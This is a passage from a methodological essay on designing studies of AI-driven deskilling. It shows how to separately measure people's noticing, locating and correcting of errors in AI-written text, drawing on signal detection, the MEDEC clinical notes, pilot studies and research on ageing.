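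The number of changes a person makes is a poor measure of correction. In the teaching video study by Dong and colleagues, for example, experts revised their ratings nearly as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong.

Measuring needless changes requires error-free items that people can edit. Goulas and colleagues showed teachers only wrong marks, so they couldn't measure how often teachers would have changed a fair one. Sekwenz and colleagues included harmless posts, but they dropped 39 of 489 participants for technical problems or for reporting such posts. This is a reasonable way to remove careless people from an experiment on AI design, but in a deskilling study it would remove some of the people whose judgment had declined.

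Expertise seems to protect against such mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' study, readers who weren't doctors flagged errors in 17 percent of the error-free reports, while senior radiologists flagged errors in none of them. The readers flagged errors rather than editing the reports, but people who object to correct sentences will presumably rewrite some of them when they can.

Because the marks in the procedure above must always be right, none of the marked passages can be free of errors. A researcher can still record changes outside the marked sentence, and can add a short editing task with unmarked passages, most of them error-free. The researcher should count changes that make a correct passage wrong separately from harmless rewording, because they suggest a lack of knowledge, while rewording may only reflect a stylistic preference.

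### Fixing an error without finding it

A reviewer of the clinic passage might distrust it, work through the first three sentences herself and write a new ending without looking closely at the 90 percent figure. Her version would be correct, but it wouldn't show that she could find the error. Ben could get the same result with less effort by asking the AI to write the passage again.

In a flight simulator study by Nikolic and Sarter, pilots often recovered without diagnosing the problem. *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?*, by Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert, describes the study's three events as an unexpected and difficult clearance to climb and two problems with awareness of what mode the automation was in. Nikolic and Sarter compared the pilots' actions with a standard path for handling such events and questioned the pilots afterwards about the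 aircraft's systems. The pilots seldom followed that path and relied on high levels of automation to manage the consequences of an error.

The pilots still completed the flight successfully overall, as Nikolic and Sarter reported in their earlier account. A score based only on the outcome would have missed almost everything the study found. The pilots' methods varied widely, and late detection made the disturbances more severe. The study did not compare them with pilots who used less automation, so it can't show that automation weakened their ability to diagnose.

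A study of error management training from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, distinguishes fixing an error from resolving the problem it caused, and counts both as responses to the error. A pilot who returns the aircraft to the right altitude without knowing why it deviated has resolved the problem, but it may return if the cause is still there.

Researchers should score the outcome with the rubric and record the method of correction separately. The method might be an edit to the faulty sentence, a rewrite of the whole passage, a deletion, or a new version from an AI. Software that saves each version of the text makes these easy to tell apart. A successful rewrite of the whole passage counts as a correction but gets no credit for locating the error.

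Planted errors make regeneration look better than it is. The AI originally wrote "about 8 percent", and the researcher changed it, so a regenerated version will probably be right. If the AI had made the mistake itself, it might well repeat it.

People have no AI tools in the main test, so regeneration can't distort its results. But people who will always have AI at work may reasonably want to know how well they correct errors with it. A separate set of items can measure this, provided everyone uses the same version of the same model and the researcher saves their requests. If people's unaided scores fall over a year while their aided scores stay steady, they have lost a skill that the AI can replace only while it is available and right.

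### Inability, reluctance and lack of authority

Leaving an error in place shows a lack of correction skill only when the reviewer can't work out the right answer. She may also leave it because she doesn't want to overrule the AI or isn't allowed to change the text.

The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment were almost certainly able to correct the marks, since they had the checklist and were free to give any mark. The researchers therefore attribute the effect of the AI label to reluctance to override an AI. That reluctance explains only part of the remaining error, since teachers also left much of it in place when they thought a colleague had given the mark. Some may have been in a hurry or disagreed about what the answers were worth.

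The reason the AI label had this effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI, whether the mark was harsh or generous.

If a year of AI use made people more deferential in this way, their revisions would get worse even if they had lost no skill. The researcher can separate deference from loss of skill by asking what the figure should be and then, separately, what the person would do with the passage. Marking the errors also helps, because the researcher has already confirmed them and nobody has to contradict the AI on their own judgment. Payment can encourage people to try harder. Sekwenz and colleagues offered up to £2 on top of a fixed £1.60 for choosing the right provisions and explaining them well.

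A person's authority to make corrections matters mostly when scoring records of real work. A clinic receptionist who knows that 90 percent should be 8 may have no right to alter medical information, and should tell a doctor instead. The rubric would count this as no change, so such cases need a separate label, such as "referred", and a note of whether she gave the right figure. In a test, the instructions can tell everyone that they may change whatever they think is wrong.

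## Analysing the three scores together

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) scored two medical doctors on noticing, locating and correcting errors in clinical notes. Between them, the doctors judged 569 notes. Each note was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Some errors were wrong answers written into notes taken from medical exam questions. Others were in real hospital notes, where medical students had replaced a term with a similar but wrong one. The doctors said whether each note contained an error and, if so, gave the number of the faulty sentence and wrote a correction.

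| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error flag (share of notes judged correctly) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Error sentence (share of notes judged correctly) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Correction (similarity to the reference answer) | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Calling a sound note sound counts as correct in the first two rows. From the scores alone, Doctor 1 appears better at noticing errors, Doctor 2 much better at correcting them, and the two equally good at locating them, but the details support only part of this.

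### What separates the two doctors

Doctor 1's lead in noticing probably comes from flagging more freely. *MEDEC* doesn't report how many notes each doctor judged, but the published rates fit only certain whole numbers. Doctor 1 seems to have judged 255 notes (238 faulty) and Doctor 2 310 notes (288 faulty). These add up to 565, close to the stated total, so the doctors must have judged mostly different notes. Doctor 1 flagged 193 of the faulty notes and 7 of the 17 sound ones. Doctor 2 flagged 206 of the faulty notes and 6 of the 22 sound ones.

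These counts give Doctor 1 a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of −0.33, and Doctor 2 a d′ of about 1.17 and a c of 0.02. The doctors were about equally good at telling faulty notes from sound ones, although the false-alarm rates are very uncertain because there were so few sound notes. Flagging freely raised the accuracy score because 93 percent of the notes were faulty, and someone who flagged every note would have scored 0.93, higher than either doctor.

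For localization, the paper also reports the share of faulty notes each doctor flagged and the share in which the doctor found the right sentence. For diagnosis errors, Doctor 1 flagged 83 percent of the notes and found the right sentence in 69 percent, while Doctor 2 flagged 72 percent and found it in 68 percent. Dividing the second share by the first shows that Doctor 1 located about 83 percent of the diagnosis errors he or she flagged, and Doctor 2 about 94 percent.

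Across all types of error, both doctors found the right sentence in 66 percent of the faulty notes, although the previous comparison makes Doctor 2 look better at localization. Doctor 1 flagged more notes but did not locate more errors, as we would expect if the extra flags were lucky guesses. By the method that Carrigan and colleagues used for mammograms, about 31 of Doctor 1's 193 hits would be lucky. Most of those would come with a wrong sentence, and Doctor 1 chose a wrong sentence in 35 of the hits.

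Although the two doctors' overall sentence scores were equal, Doctor 1 scored higher on the exam-based notes (0.77 against 0.65) and Doctor 2 scored higher on the hospital notes (0.71 against 0.42). Their flag scores on the hospital notes were nearly the same, at 0.76 for Doctor 1 and 0.77 for Doctor 2. Every error planted in a hospital note had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so Doctor 1 may often have noticed the contradiction but named one of the sentences it contradicted.

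The gap between the doctors' correction scores is the largest of the three, but it isn't clear evidence of a difference in skill. The score averages three measures of how similar a correction is to the reference sentence, and Doctor 1 wrote longer corrections. In one note, both doctors correctly replaced the planted diagnosis, aortic stenosis, with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Doctor 2's sentence matched the reference word for word, but Doctor 1 also reworded the rest of the sentence and would have lost points for it.

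The correction score also covers only faulty notes for which the doctor offered a correction. In another faulty note, the right step was to refer the patient for an endoscopy. Doctor 1 sensed an error but proposed following up an unrelated biopsy, which would have lowered Doctor 1's correction score. Doctor 2 called the note sound, so it did not affect Doctor 2's correction score.

*Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter rule from a contest that used the same collection of notes. A missed error or a needless correction scores 0, and leaving an error-free note alone scores 1. Switching to this rule moves one of the contest's programs from third place to eleventh. If the doctors wrote a correction for every note they flagged, the rule would give them about 0.38 and 0.52, shrinking the gap from 0.26 to 0.14. However, the stricter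 score again mixes noticing errors with correcting them.

Some of the gap may still be real. In a note about a boy with an immune disorder, Doctor 2 named the right disease, and Doctor 1 suggested a related but different one. Raters who didn't know which doctor wrote each correction could have shown how much of the gap was due to wording. If the items had been marked, both doctors would have corrected the same errors.

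### When one score falls further than another

A deskilling study compares changes in scores, and the size of each change depends on the items. Suppose a year of AI use weakens noticing and correction equally, by half a standard deviation on the bell curve used to calculate d′, while false alarms stay the same.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing easy errors | 95% | 87% | 8 points |
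| Noticing harder errors | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Correcting marked errors | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

A researcher who tested noticing only with the easy errors would see it fall by 8 points while correction fell by 20, and might conclude that AI use mainly harms correction. In a test with 20 faulty passages, 8 points is one or two passages per person, which a small study could easily miss. The drop in noticing is small because of a ceiling effect, meaning that people score so close to the maximum that the test has little room to show a difference. If they had started at 99 percent, the same loss of skill would have lowered their score only to 97.

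Changing the unit also changes which step seems to have declined more. In percentage points, correction fell further than noticing of the easy errors. On the bell curve, the two fell equally. In odds (successes for every failure), noticing fell further, from 19 to about 7 (a factor of 2.7), while correction fell from 1.5 to about 0.67 (a factor of 2.2).

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about memory research. He imagined an experiment in which the chance of recalling something drops faster in one condition than in another, then drew four curves that might relate the quality of a memory to the chance of recall. The same data implied that memories faded faster in the first condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and more slowly in the first condition under the fourth.

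Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether one cares about speed or time. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of this problem more than thirty years after Loftus described it. They also include d′ among the measures whose relation to the underlying ability may not be linear, so converting percentages to d′ is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in ability.

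An interaction holds on every scale only if the order of the scores reverses, which Loftus calls a crossover interaction. Suppose two groups start level and use different AI tools for a year. Afterwards, the first group notices 50 percent of errors and corrects 60 percent of marked ones, while the second notices 65 percent and corrects 45 percent. The first group is now worse at noticing and better at correcting, and no rescaling of either score can change that. With only one AI group, the most convincing dissociation is a fall in one score while another holds steady or rises, because a fall remains a fall on any scale. Two falls of different sizes are weaker evidence, and the researcher should at least check that the same score falls further in percentage points, on the bell curve and in odds.

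A floor causes the same problem for low scores. People who guess which of five sentences contains the error are right 20 percent of the time, so a group that starts at 25 percent for localization can lose nearly all of its skill while its score falls by less than 5 points.

### Unequal difficulty and reliability

Researchers who study schizophrenia have long faced this problem, since patients do worse than other people on almost every task. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Chapman and Chapman recall beginning to suspect that some apparently specific deficits, including ones they had found themselves, came from this general one. A general deficit produces the largest gap on tasks with the most reliable and most varied scores, which tend to be tasks of medium difficulty. Surprisingly many published findings turned out to be artifacts of this kind.

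Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. The measured difference in standard deviations is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. Suppose both skills fall by 0.5 standard deviations, but the noticing test has 40 passages and a reliability of 0.81, while the correction test has only 10 passages and a reliability of 0.49. The measured falls will be 0.45 and 0.35, so noticing will seem to have fallen more.

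*Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, a recent example, asked whether patients have more trouble recognizing emotions in faces than making other judgments about faces. The gap between the two deficits was 0.22 standard deviations in tasks where scores were not close to the ceiling, but only 0.06 in tasks where they were. The evidence that closeness to the ceiling caused this difference was suggestive but not statistically significant. The abstract of *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia* explains that tasks measure ability imprecisely when they are too easy or too hard, and that this makes groups look more alike.

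Chapman and Chapman's remedy was to match tasks on difficulty and reliability. Matching helps, but it isn't a guarantee. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) reports simulations in which true score variance, a statistic meant to capture how well a test separates people, predicted this only weakly. How well a test separates people depends on a complicated mix of the test's properties.

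The researcher can keep only the errors whose noticing and correction rates in the pilot study described earlier were both between about 40 and 80 percent. The noticing and correction sets should also contain about the same number of faulty passages, and the researcher should report the reliability of each score.

### Showing that a step has not declined

Suppose correction falls by 8 points and noticing by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The fall in correction is just statistically significant and the fall in noticing isn't, but this doesn't show that AI use weakened correction and left noticing intact. The two falls differ by only 2 points. If they are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from −9 to 13 points, so the data don't show which skill declined more.

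Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this mistake in 513 neuroscience articles from leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers had reason to compare two effects. They tested the difference between the effects in 78 articles. In the other 79, they noted at least once that one effect was significant and the other wasn't, without testing the difference. A claim of dissociation needs that test. *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, a study of people with lifelong trouble recognizing faces, includes it. The participants scored abnormally low with faces and within the normal range with objects, and the researchers also tested whether the deficit was larger with faces than with objects.

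A significant difference between the steps still doesn't show that noticing was unharmed, since both may have declined. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher sets a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and tests whether the data rule out a change that large. In a deskilling study only declines matter, so a one-sided test is enough. The researcher calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the change and checks whether its lower end excludes a decline as large as the margin.

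For example, suppose the margin is a fall of 5 points in the hit rate, and the rate falls by 2 points more in the AI group than in the comparison group. If the interval runs from −7 to 3, the result is inconclusive, because a fall of 6 or 7 points is still plausible. Testing four times as many people would halve the interval's width. If the estimate stayed the same, the interval would then run from −4.5 to 0.5 and rule out a fall of 5 points.

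*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Lakens, gives a similar example in which two groups' moods differ by 0.32 points and any difference under half a point is too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With the same difference and 200 people per group, an equivalence test rules out a difference of half a point or more, and an ordinary test shows that the difference isn't zero. A decline can likewise be statistically significant and too small to matter.

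The margin should be based on the consequences of missing errors. If a clinic uses 1,000 AI-written passages a year and 50 are faulty, a 5-point fall in the hit rate means that two or three more faulty passages go unnoticed each year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the errors could affect patients. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any decline can be called negligible if the margin can be widened afterwards.

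Equivalence tests need many people. Suppose each person's d′ has a standard error of 0.43, as Ben's did, true changes in d′ have a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, and AI use has no effect on the average. A study would then need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a fall of 0.2 in d′, or about 36 in each group to have the same chance of ruling out a fall of 0.4. For Ben, whose d′ was 1.35, a fall of 0.2 would mean flagging 68 percent of faulty passages instead of 75 percent, at the same false-alarm rate.

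Adding participants won't help if the items are too easy. In the earlier example, a loss of half a standard deviation lowered a group's score from 99 percent to 97. A large study would confirm that this drop is well within a margin of 5 points, although the same loss would lower the group's score on harder errors by 20 points.

### A model for all the answers

The comparison group shows how much scores change without AI use. In this example, noticing is the hit rate, and false alarms don't change.

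| | AI group | Comparison group | Extra change in AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 70% → 64% | 70% → 68% | −4 points |
| Correcting marked errors | 65% → 50% | 65% → 62% | −12 points |

The extra change in each row is the group × time interaction for that step. The two extra changes differ by 8 points, which is the group × time × step interaction that a dissociation caused by AI use would produce. On the bell-curve scale the extra changes are −0.11 and −0.31, so the conclusion holds in both units.

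To judge whether 8 points could be due to chance, the researcher should analyse individual answers, not percentages. Ordinary methods for averages ignore the limits of the scale. *Mirror symmetry and aging* gives the example of an average accuracy of 90 percent with a confidence interval from 65 to 115 percent. These methods can also produce false interactions, as models tend to do when their assumptions don't suit the scale of the outcome (Domingue et al., 2022). *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists right/wrong answers and scales with floors and ceilings among the situations where interactions can appear or vanish depending on the choice of scale.

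A suitable model has one equation for noticing and another for localization and correction:

z(chance of flagging a passage) = −c + d′x + person + item

z(chance of a right answer) = b + person + item

Here x is ½ for a faulty passage and −½ for a clean one, which gives the earlier formulas for d′ and c. The group's skill at localization or correction is b. The researcher estimates d′, c and a separate b for localization and correction, for each group and test date. For localization, the model should also allow for lucky guesses. The researcher then tests the three-way interaction by comparing the extra changes in d′ and the two values of b. All are in standard deviations, but comparing them assumes that a standard deviation means about the same thing for each step.

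The person and item terms are random effects, which treat the participants as a sample of the people who might have taken part and the planted errors as a sample of the errors an AI might make. Without the item term, three unusually hard passages could produce a result that wouldn't recur with other passages. The model should also let the effect of AI use on each step vary from person to person. Otherwise it treats 40 answers from one person as 40 independent pieces of evidence about that effect, and the result looks far more certain than it is.

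Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend this kind of model for studies of how well people detect lies. Calculating d′ for each person and averaging is fine for describing a group but less good for testing differences. According to *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses*, the mixed model gives nearly unbiased estimates, keeps false positives at the intended rate and detects real differences more often. That paper comes with mesdt, a free package for the statistics program R. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* used R for a mixed model of this kind because SPSS, another common statistics program, gives biased estimates for it.

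The latter paper also compares two ways of using the first test. One analyses the change in score, as in the table above. The other predicts the later score from the group and the earlier score. If the researcher assigned people to AI use at random, both methods give the right answer on average, and the second is usually more precise. If people chose for themselves whether to use AI, the groups may differ from the start and the two methods can disagree. In that case, the researcher should choose one method in advance, explain why and report the other as a check.

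If AI use has no effect on any of the three steps and the tests are independent, testing each step at the 5 percent level gives a 14 percent probability of at least one false positive. Holm's method reduces this to 5 percent or less. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first one that is above its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.20, only the first is significant. If the study also tests c, there are four p-values and the first threshold is 0.0125.

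Detecting a dissociation takes more people than detecting a decline in one step. If the estimated changes in two steps are independent and equally precise, the difference between them has 1.4 times the standard error of either one, so detecting an 8-point difference takes about twice as many people as detecting an 8-point decline.

### What conditional scores cost

Besides the selection problem described earlier, conditional scores waste data. Suppose people correct 60 percent of the errors they have a chance to correct. With 20 marked errors, the standard error of one person's correction rate is 11 points. Now suppose the errors are unmarked, and the researcher scores correction only for those the person noticed and located. If each person notices and locates 12 of 20 errors before the year of AI use and 6 of 20 after it, the standard error is 14 points on the first test and 20 on the second.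 The standard error of the change between tests is 24 points, compared with 15 with marked errors. If this were the only source of uncertainty, the study would need 2.5 times as many people to measure the change with the same precision.

People whose noticing has declined have the fewest noticed errors to score, so researchers lose the most data about the people they most need to study. Anyone who notices no errors has no conditional score.

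A conditional score can be based on only a few errors. In *MEDEC*, Doctor 2 seems to have judged 7 notes that named the wrong infectious organism, flagged 3 of them and found the right sentence in 2. That gives a conditional localization score of 67 percent, but one different answer would have made it 33 or 100. A conditional score can still describe how people's checking works in practice, as long as the study reports how many errors it is based on and uses the marked items to compare skills.

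### Patterns across the three scores

The table lists patterns a study might find and what could explain them. "Down" means a score fell significantly more than in the comparison group, and "steady" means an equivalence test ruled out a meaningful fall. The localization score comes from passages that people knew contained an error, and the correction score comes from marked items. Under theories of how people lose skills, some patterns are more likely than others, but each pattern could also occur without any loss of skill, or because of a different loss from the one it suggests.

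| Noticing | Localization | Correction | Candidate explanation | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ steady, c up | Steady | Steady | People trust AI output more and need stronger evidence before they object | They expect few errors, or flagging takes more effort |
| d′ down | Steady | Steady | People read closely only when they know there is an error | The noticing test was more reliable than the others |
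| d′ steady | Down | Steady | People still sense errors but are worse at tracing them | They chose sentences carelessly |
| d′ down | Down | Steady | People search less thoroughly but still know the subject | The marked errors were too easy to correct |
| d′ steady | Steady | Down | People recognize wrong answers but are worse at producing right ones | They were reluctant to write corrections, or the other two tests were too easy |
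| d′ down | Down | Down | People have lost knowledge that all three steps require | They were tired or made less effort |
| d′ steady | Steady | Steady | AI use caused no meaningful loss of these skills | All three tests were too easy, or the period of AI use was too short |

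## Which step deskilling could be expected to weaken

People who let AI do work they used to do themselves might first lose the ability to correct errors, because the AI now produces the answers and they only judge them. Or they might first stop noticing errors, because the AI is usually right and they look less carefully. There are good arguments for both predictions, and a researcher who considers them can choose planted errors that help show which is right.

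### Why correction might decline first

Doubting an answer takes less knowledge than producing the right one. A reviewer can doubt the 90 percent in the clinic passage because she vaguely remembers that screening tests for rare diseases give many false positives. To replace it with 8 percent, she has to know which patients to count and which number to divide by which. If her knowledge fades gradually, there should be a period when she can still doubt the figure but can't correct it. She would then review like Carol, who was right to object to the figure but wrong about what it should be.

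Reviewing AI output also gives people more practice at judging than at correcting. In *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici divide work with generative AI into assessing the task, writing a prompt, evaluating the output, and then accepting, regenerating or editing it. They applied this scheme to seven studies of AI at work. Workers had to evaluate the output in six of them, but the paper lists editing as necessary in only one, an experiment with programmers. In another, professionals who used ChatGPT for a writing task had to judge whether its text was suitable, but seem to have changed it little or not at all.

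Crowston and Bolici speculate that deskilling is more likely where output is easy to assess and needs little editing. They use "deskilling" to mean that a job requires less skill, and they infer it mainly from studies in which AI helped novices more than experts. These studies don't show that anyone lost an ability, because a job can require less skill while the people doing it remain as capable. The scheme is still useful for predicting losses, because it identifies which skills people continue to use in a job. In a study of customer support, for example, the AI suggested documents, and the employee judged whether they fitted the customer's problem but never edited them.

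*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme division of work. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three sessions at an X-ray facility, totalling more than 50 hours. A lead agent assigned tasks to four specialist agents that operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and reported the results. Afterwards, an AI model used the transcripts to identify who had introduced, first caught and fixed each of the 392 known errors.

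Across the three sessions, the scientist was the first to catch 53 of the agents' 335 errors, or 16 percent. By session, the share was 12, 12 and 26 percent for the specialist agents' errors, and 23, 5 and 17 percent for the lead agent's. The scientist made only 1 of the 145 fixes that the audit credits to a particular participant, and that fix concerned the software connecting the agents to the instrument.

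In one case, the scientist noticed an error when a chart showed the measurements on a 0.05 mm grid, although the minimum step was supposed to be 0.01 mm. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the setting had no effect. One of the specialist agents then located the error and corrected the program.

These figures only show who did the work, and the scientist may have been able to repair the program. The 16 percent isn't a hit rate either, since an agent often caught an error before the scientist could, and nobody knows how many errors everyone missed. But the figures do show how uneven practice can become, since the scientist caught dozens of errors and corrected almost none.

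The agents caught the other 84 percent of their errors themselves, which weakens the argument because it shows that AI can take over much of the noticing as well. People who leave both steps to AI get little practice at either.

### Evidence from ageing

Research on ageing has found the pattern this argument predicts. MacKay et al. (1999), in *Aging on the input versus output side*, briefly showed people correctly spelled words, such as "endeavor", and misspelled ones, such as "endeavuor". Older adults recognized correct and incorrect spellings as readily as young adults did, but were worse at retrieving the spellings they had just seen. MacKay et al. ruled out several other explanations, including education, general slowing and scores too close to the floor or ceiling. However, retrieving a spelling is not quite the same as correcting one, since some of the words people had to retrieve were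 misspelled.

Recognition may last only for errors that are easy to notice. The older adults in Shafto's study detected misspellings as well as the young adults did, but were worse at detecting errors of grammar or meaning. She also cites evidence that background noise makes people worse at proofreading for errors of grammar or meaning, but not for misspellings. AI models seldom misspell words, and their more serious errors, such as a wrong probability, usually take some thought to notice, so the results for spelling are a poor guide to how well people will keep noticing those errors.

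Ageing is also only an analogy for disuse. An older adult who can't recall how to spell a word may have been writing it all her life, while a worker who relies on AI has stopped practising a skill. In *Age-Linked Declines in Retrieving Orthographic Knowledge* (MacKay and Abrams, 1998), young, older and very old adults wrote down difficult words from a recording. Misspellings increased with age, but the hours people spent reading, writing or solving crosswords did not explain the increase. The increase was greatest for common words, whereas disuse would presumably do most harm to the spelling of rare ones. These studies show that people can lose some of their ability to produce an answer while still recognizing it, but not that AI use has this effect.

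### Why noticing might decline first

People who monitor reliable automation tend to check it less than they should, which researchers call complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence and concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. A clinic employee who reviews AI-written passages between phone calls is in much the same position as the people in those studies.

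Rare errors also give a reviewer little practice at noticing. Suppose she reads 1,000 passages a year and 50 of them are faulty, so she comes across about one error a week. If a better AI model reduces the number to 5, she comes across one every ten weeks, and approving everything unread would be right 995 times out of 1,000. She also learns nothing from an error she misses unless somebody tells her about it.

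When errors are rare, people also get less practice at correcting them, so rarity alone doesn't favor either prediction. The argument that deskilling would weaken noticing depends more on how quickly each skill is likely to change. A reviewer can stop reading closely within weeks of deciding that the AI is reliable, but she will probably remember for much longer how to calculate a probability.

However, people can check less without having lost skill. Complacency could reduce unprompted noticing, or raise the response criterion, without changing d′ in the prompted test. Complacency would reduce d′ only if people also read carelessly when they knew there might be errors, or had forgotten how to look for them.

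Noticing errors also seems to be a weaker skill than correcting them, even before any deskilling. Plumb et al. (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, planted errors in two texts and compared how many of them high school and college students corrected under three conditions. Both age groups left errors uncorrected mainly because they failed to detect them, and less because they didn't know how to correct them. Plumb et al. suggest that the students may have had few strategies for finding errors, lacked motivation or misunderstood the task. Long use of a reliable AI could plausibly weaken both the strategies and the motivation.

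The skill that declines may be the one that was stronger to begin with. If a reviewer misses most errors before she ever uses AI but can correct nearly all of them when somebody points them out, she has little noticing skill to lose, and her correction score could fall much further.

### When noticing depends on knowing the answer

Both predictions assume that noticing and correction can decline separately. *Text Revision* (Hacker et al., 1994) tested how far the two skills depend on each other. In one session, people tried to detect errors of spelling, grammar and meaning in a text. In a second session, they tried to correct the same errors in workbook-like exercises, which tested whether they knew the correction even for errors they had missed. Hacker et al. then classified each error by whether the person had detected it and whether they had corrected it.

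Knowing how to correct an error in grammar or meaning was necessary for detecting it but not sufficient. People rarely detected errors they couldn't correct, and they missed many that they could. For spelling, knowing the correction was necessary and may also have been sufficient.

If the same rule holds for AI output, people who lose the knowledge to correct an error will also stop noticing it. Suppose a reviewer takes a test with 40 planted errors. She knows how to correct 30 of them and notices 20 of those 30 when they aren't marked. She notices none of the 10 she can't correct. The table shows her scores before a year of AI use and two ways they could change during it.

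| | Can correct when marked | Notices when unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| After, if she has lost knowledge | 21 of 40 (53%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| After, if she reads less carefully | 30 of 40 (75%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |

In the second row, she has forgotten how to correct 9 of the 30 errors and still notices two thirds of those she can correct. In the third row, she has forgotten nothing, but she notices fewer than half of the errors she can correct. Her noticing score is the same in both rows, and only the marked items show which change has happened.

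A single loss of knowledge can also lower correction more than noticing, which can look like a special problem with correction. In the second row, the loss has cut both of her scores by 30 percent of their starting values, which is about 22 points for correction and 15 for noticing. Correction has also fallen further on the bell curve and in odds, so the result would pass the check for scale recommended earlier, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the two scores had fallen for separate reasons.

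Under this rule, correction can decline by itself only up to a point. The reviewer starts with 10 errors that she can correct but doesn't notice. If she forgets how to correct only those, her correction score falls from 75 to 50 percent and her noticing score doesn't change. This is quite plausible, because she would probably forget her shakiest knowledge first, and that knowledge may also be too weak to make an error stand out while she reads. If she then loses any more knowledge, she will also notice fewer errors.

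Noticing has no such limit, since a reviewer who stops paying attention can miss all 40 errors without forgetting how to correct any of them. If Hacker et al.'s rule holds, a large decline in noticing without a decline in correction is easier to explain than the reverse.

The rule describes which errors people detected and corrected at a single point in time, so it doesn't prove that forgetting how to correct an error would make them miss it. Some errors may be hard both to detect and to correct because they are subtle. Ben and Carol are exceptions to the rule, since both noticed an error they couldn't correct. Such exceptions may be more common with AI output than with the texts Hacker et al. used, because a reader can doubt a surprising claim without knowing enough to correct it.

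A second experiment by Hacker et al. suggests a way to distinguish inattention from lost knowledge. Some people answered comprehension questions, some answered questions about the surface of the text, and others answered none. Both groups that answered questions detected nearly twice as many errors of meaning as the group that didn't, but no more errors of spelling or grammar. The questions seem to have made people use knowledge they already had.

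A deskilling study could add such questions to some of its unmarked passages. One question for the clinic passage might be how many healthy patients test positive. If AI users notice far fewer errors than the comparison group when passages have no questions, but about as many when they do, the AI users have probably been reading less closely. If they still notice far fewer with the questions, lost knowledge is more likely. People should never be asked for the planted figure itself, and they should get questions with clean passages too, because the questions might only make everyone more suspicious.

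### Errors that people can notice by comparison

People can notice some errors without knowing how to correct them. Suppose an AI-written report on a hospital ward gives the number of falls in May as 14 in the text and 11 in a table. Anyone who compares the two figures can tell that at least one is wrong. To correct the error, a reviewer has to find the incident records and know which incidents count as falls. Someone who has let an AI compile the report for a year may have forgotten how to do that but can still notice the mismatch.

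Errors like this are a good test of Hacker et al.'s rule. If loss of knowledge is the main effect of AI use, people should notice fewer false statements that only subject knowledge can reveal, but about as many contradictions as before. If the main effect is careless reading, they should notice fewer of both. A set of planted errors should therefore include both kinds, and people should notice them at similar rates at the start, so that ceiling effects don't produce the difference.

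Contradictions can be hard to notice even though spotting them requires little knowledge. The reader has to remember the first figure when she reaches the second, or go back and look for it. Shafto cites an experiment by Zabrucky and colleagues in which older adults were as good as young adults at detecting surface errors and violations of general knowledge, but worse at detecting contradictions within a text, especially when the conflicting parts were not next to each other. Their knowledge had held up better than their ability to compare distant parts of the text. People who are used to skimming AI output might show the same pattern through habit rather than age.

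The distance between the conflicting statements therefore matters. Even a casual reader may notice a conflict between two figures in neighboring sentences, but if the figures are three pages apart, only someone deliberately checking the report is likely to find it. Planting contradictions at both distances would show whether people have stopped checking deliberately while still noticing conflicts between nearby statements.

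### Airline pilots with faulty instruments

Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for much longer than office workers have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers graded the pilots as they flew a simulator with different amounts of automation, and asked them every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

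The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, although they practised it little. Only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make, turned off. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised, 15 of the 16 tuned the equipment correctly. But 6 failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing, and only one completed the exercise without an error. According to Casner and colleagues, the serious errors occurred when pilots didn't consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

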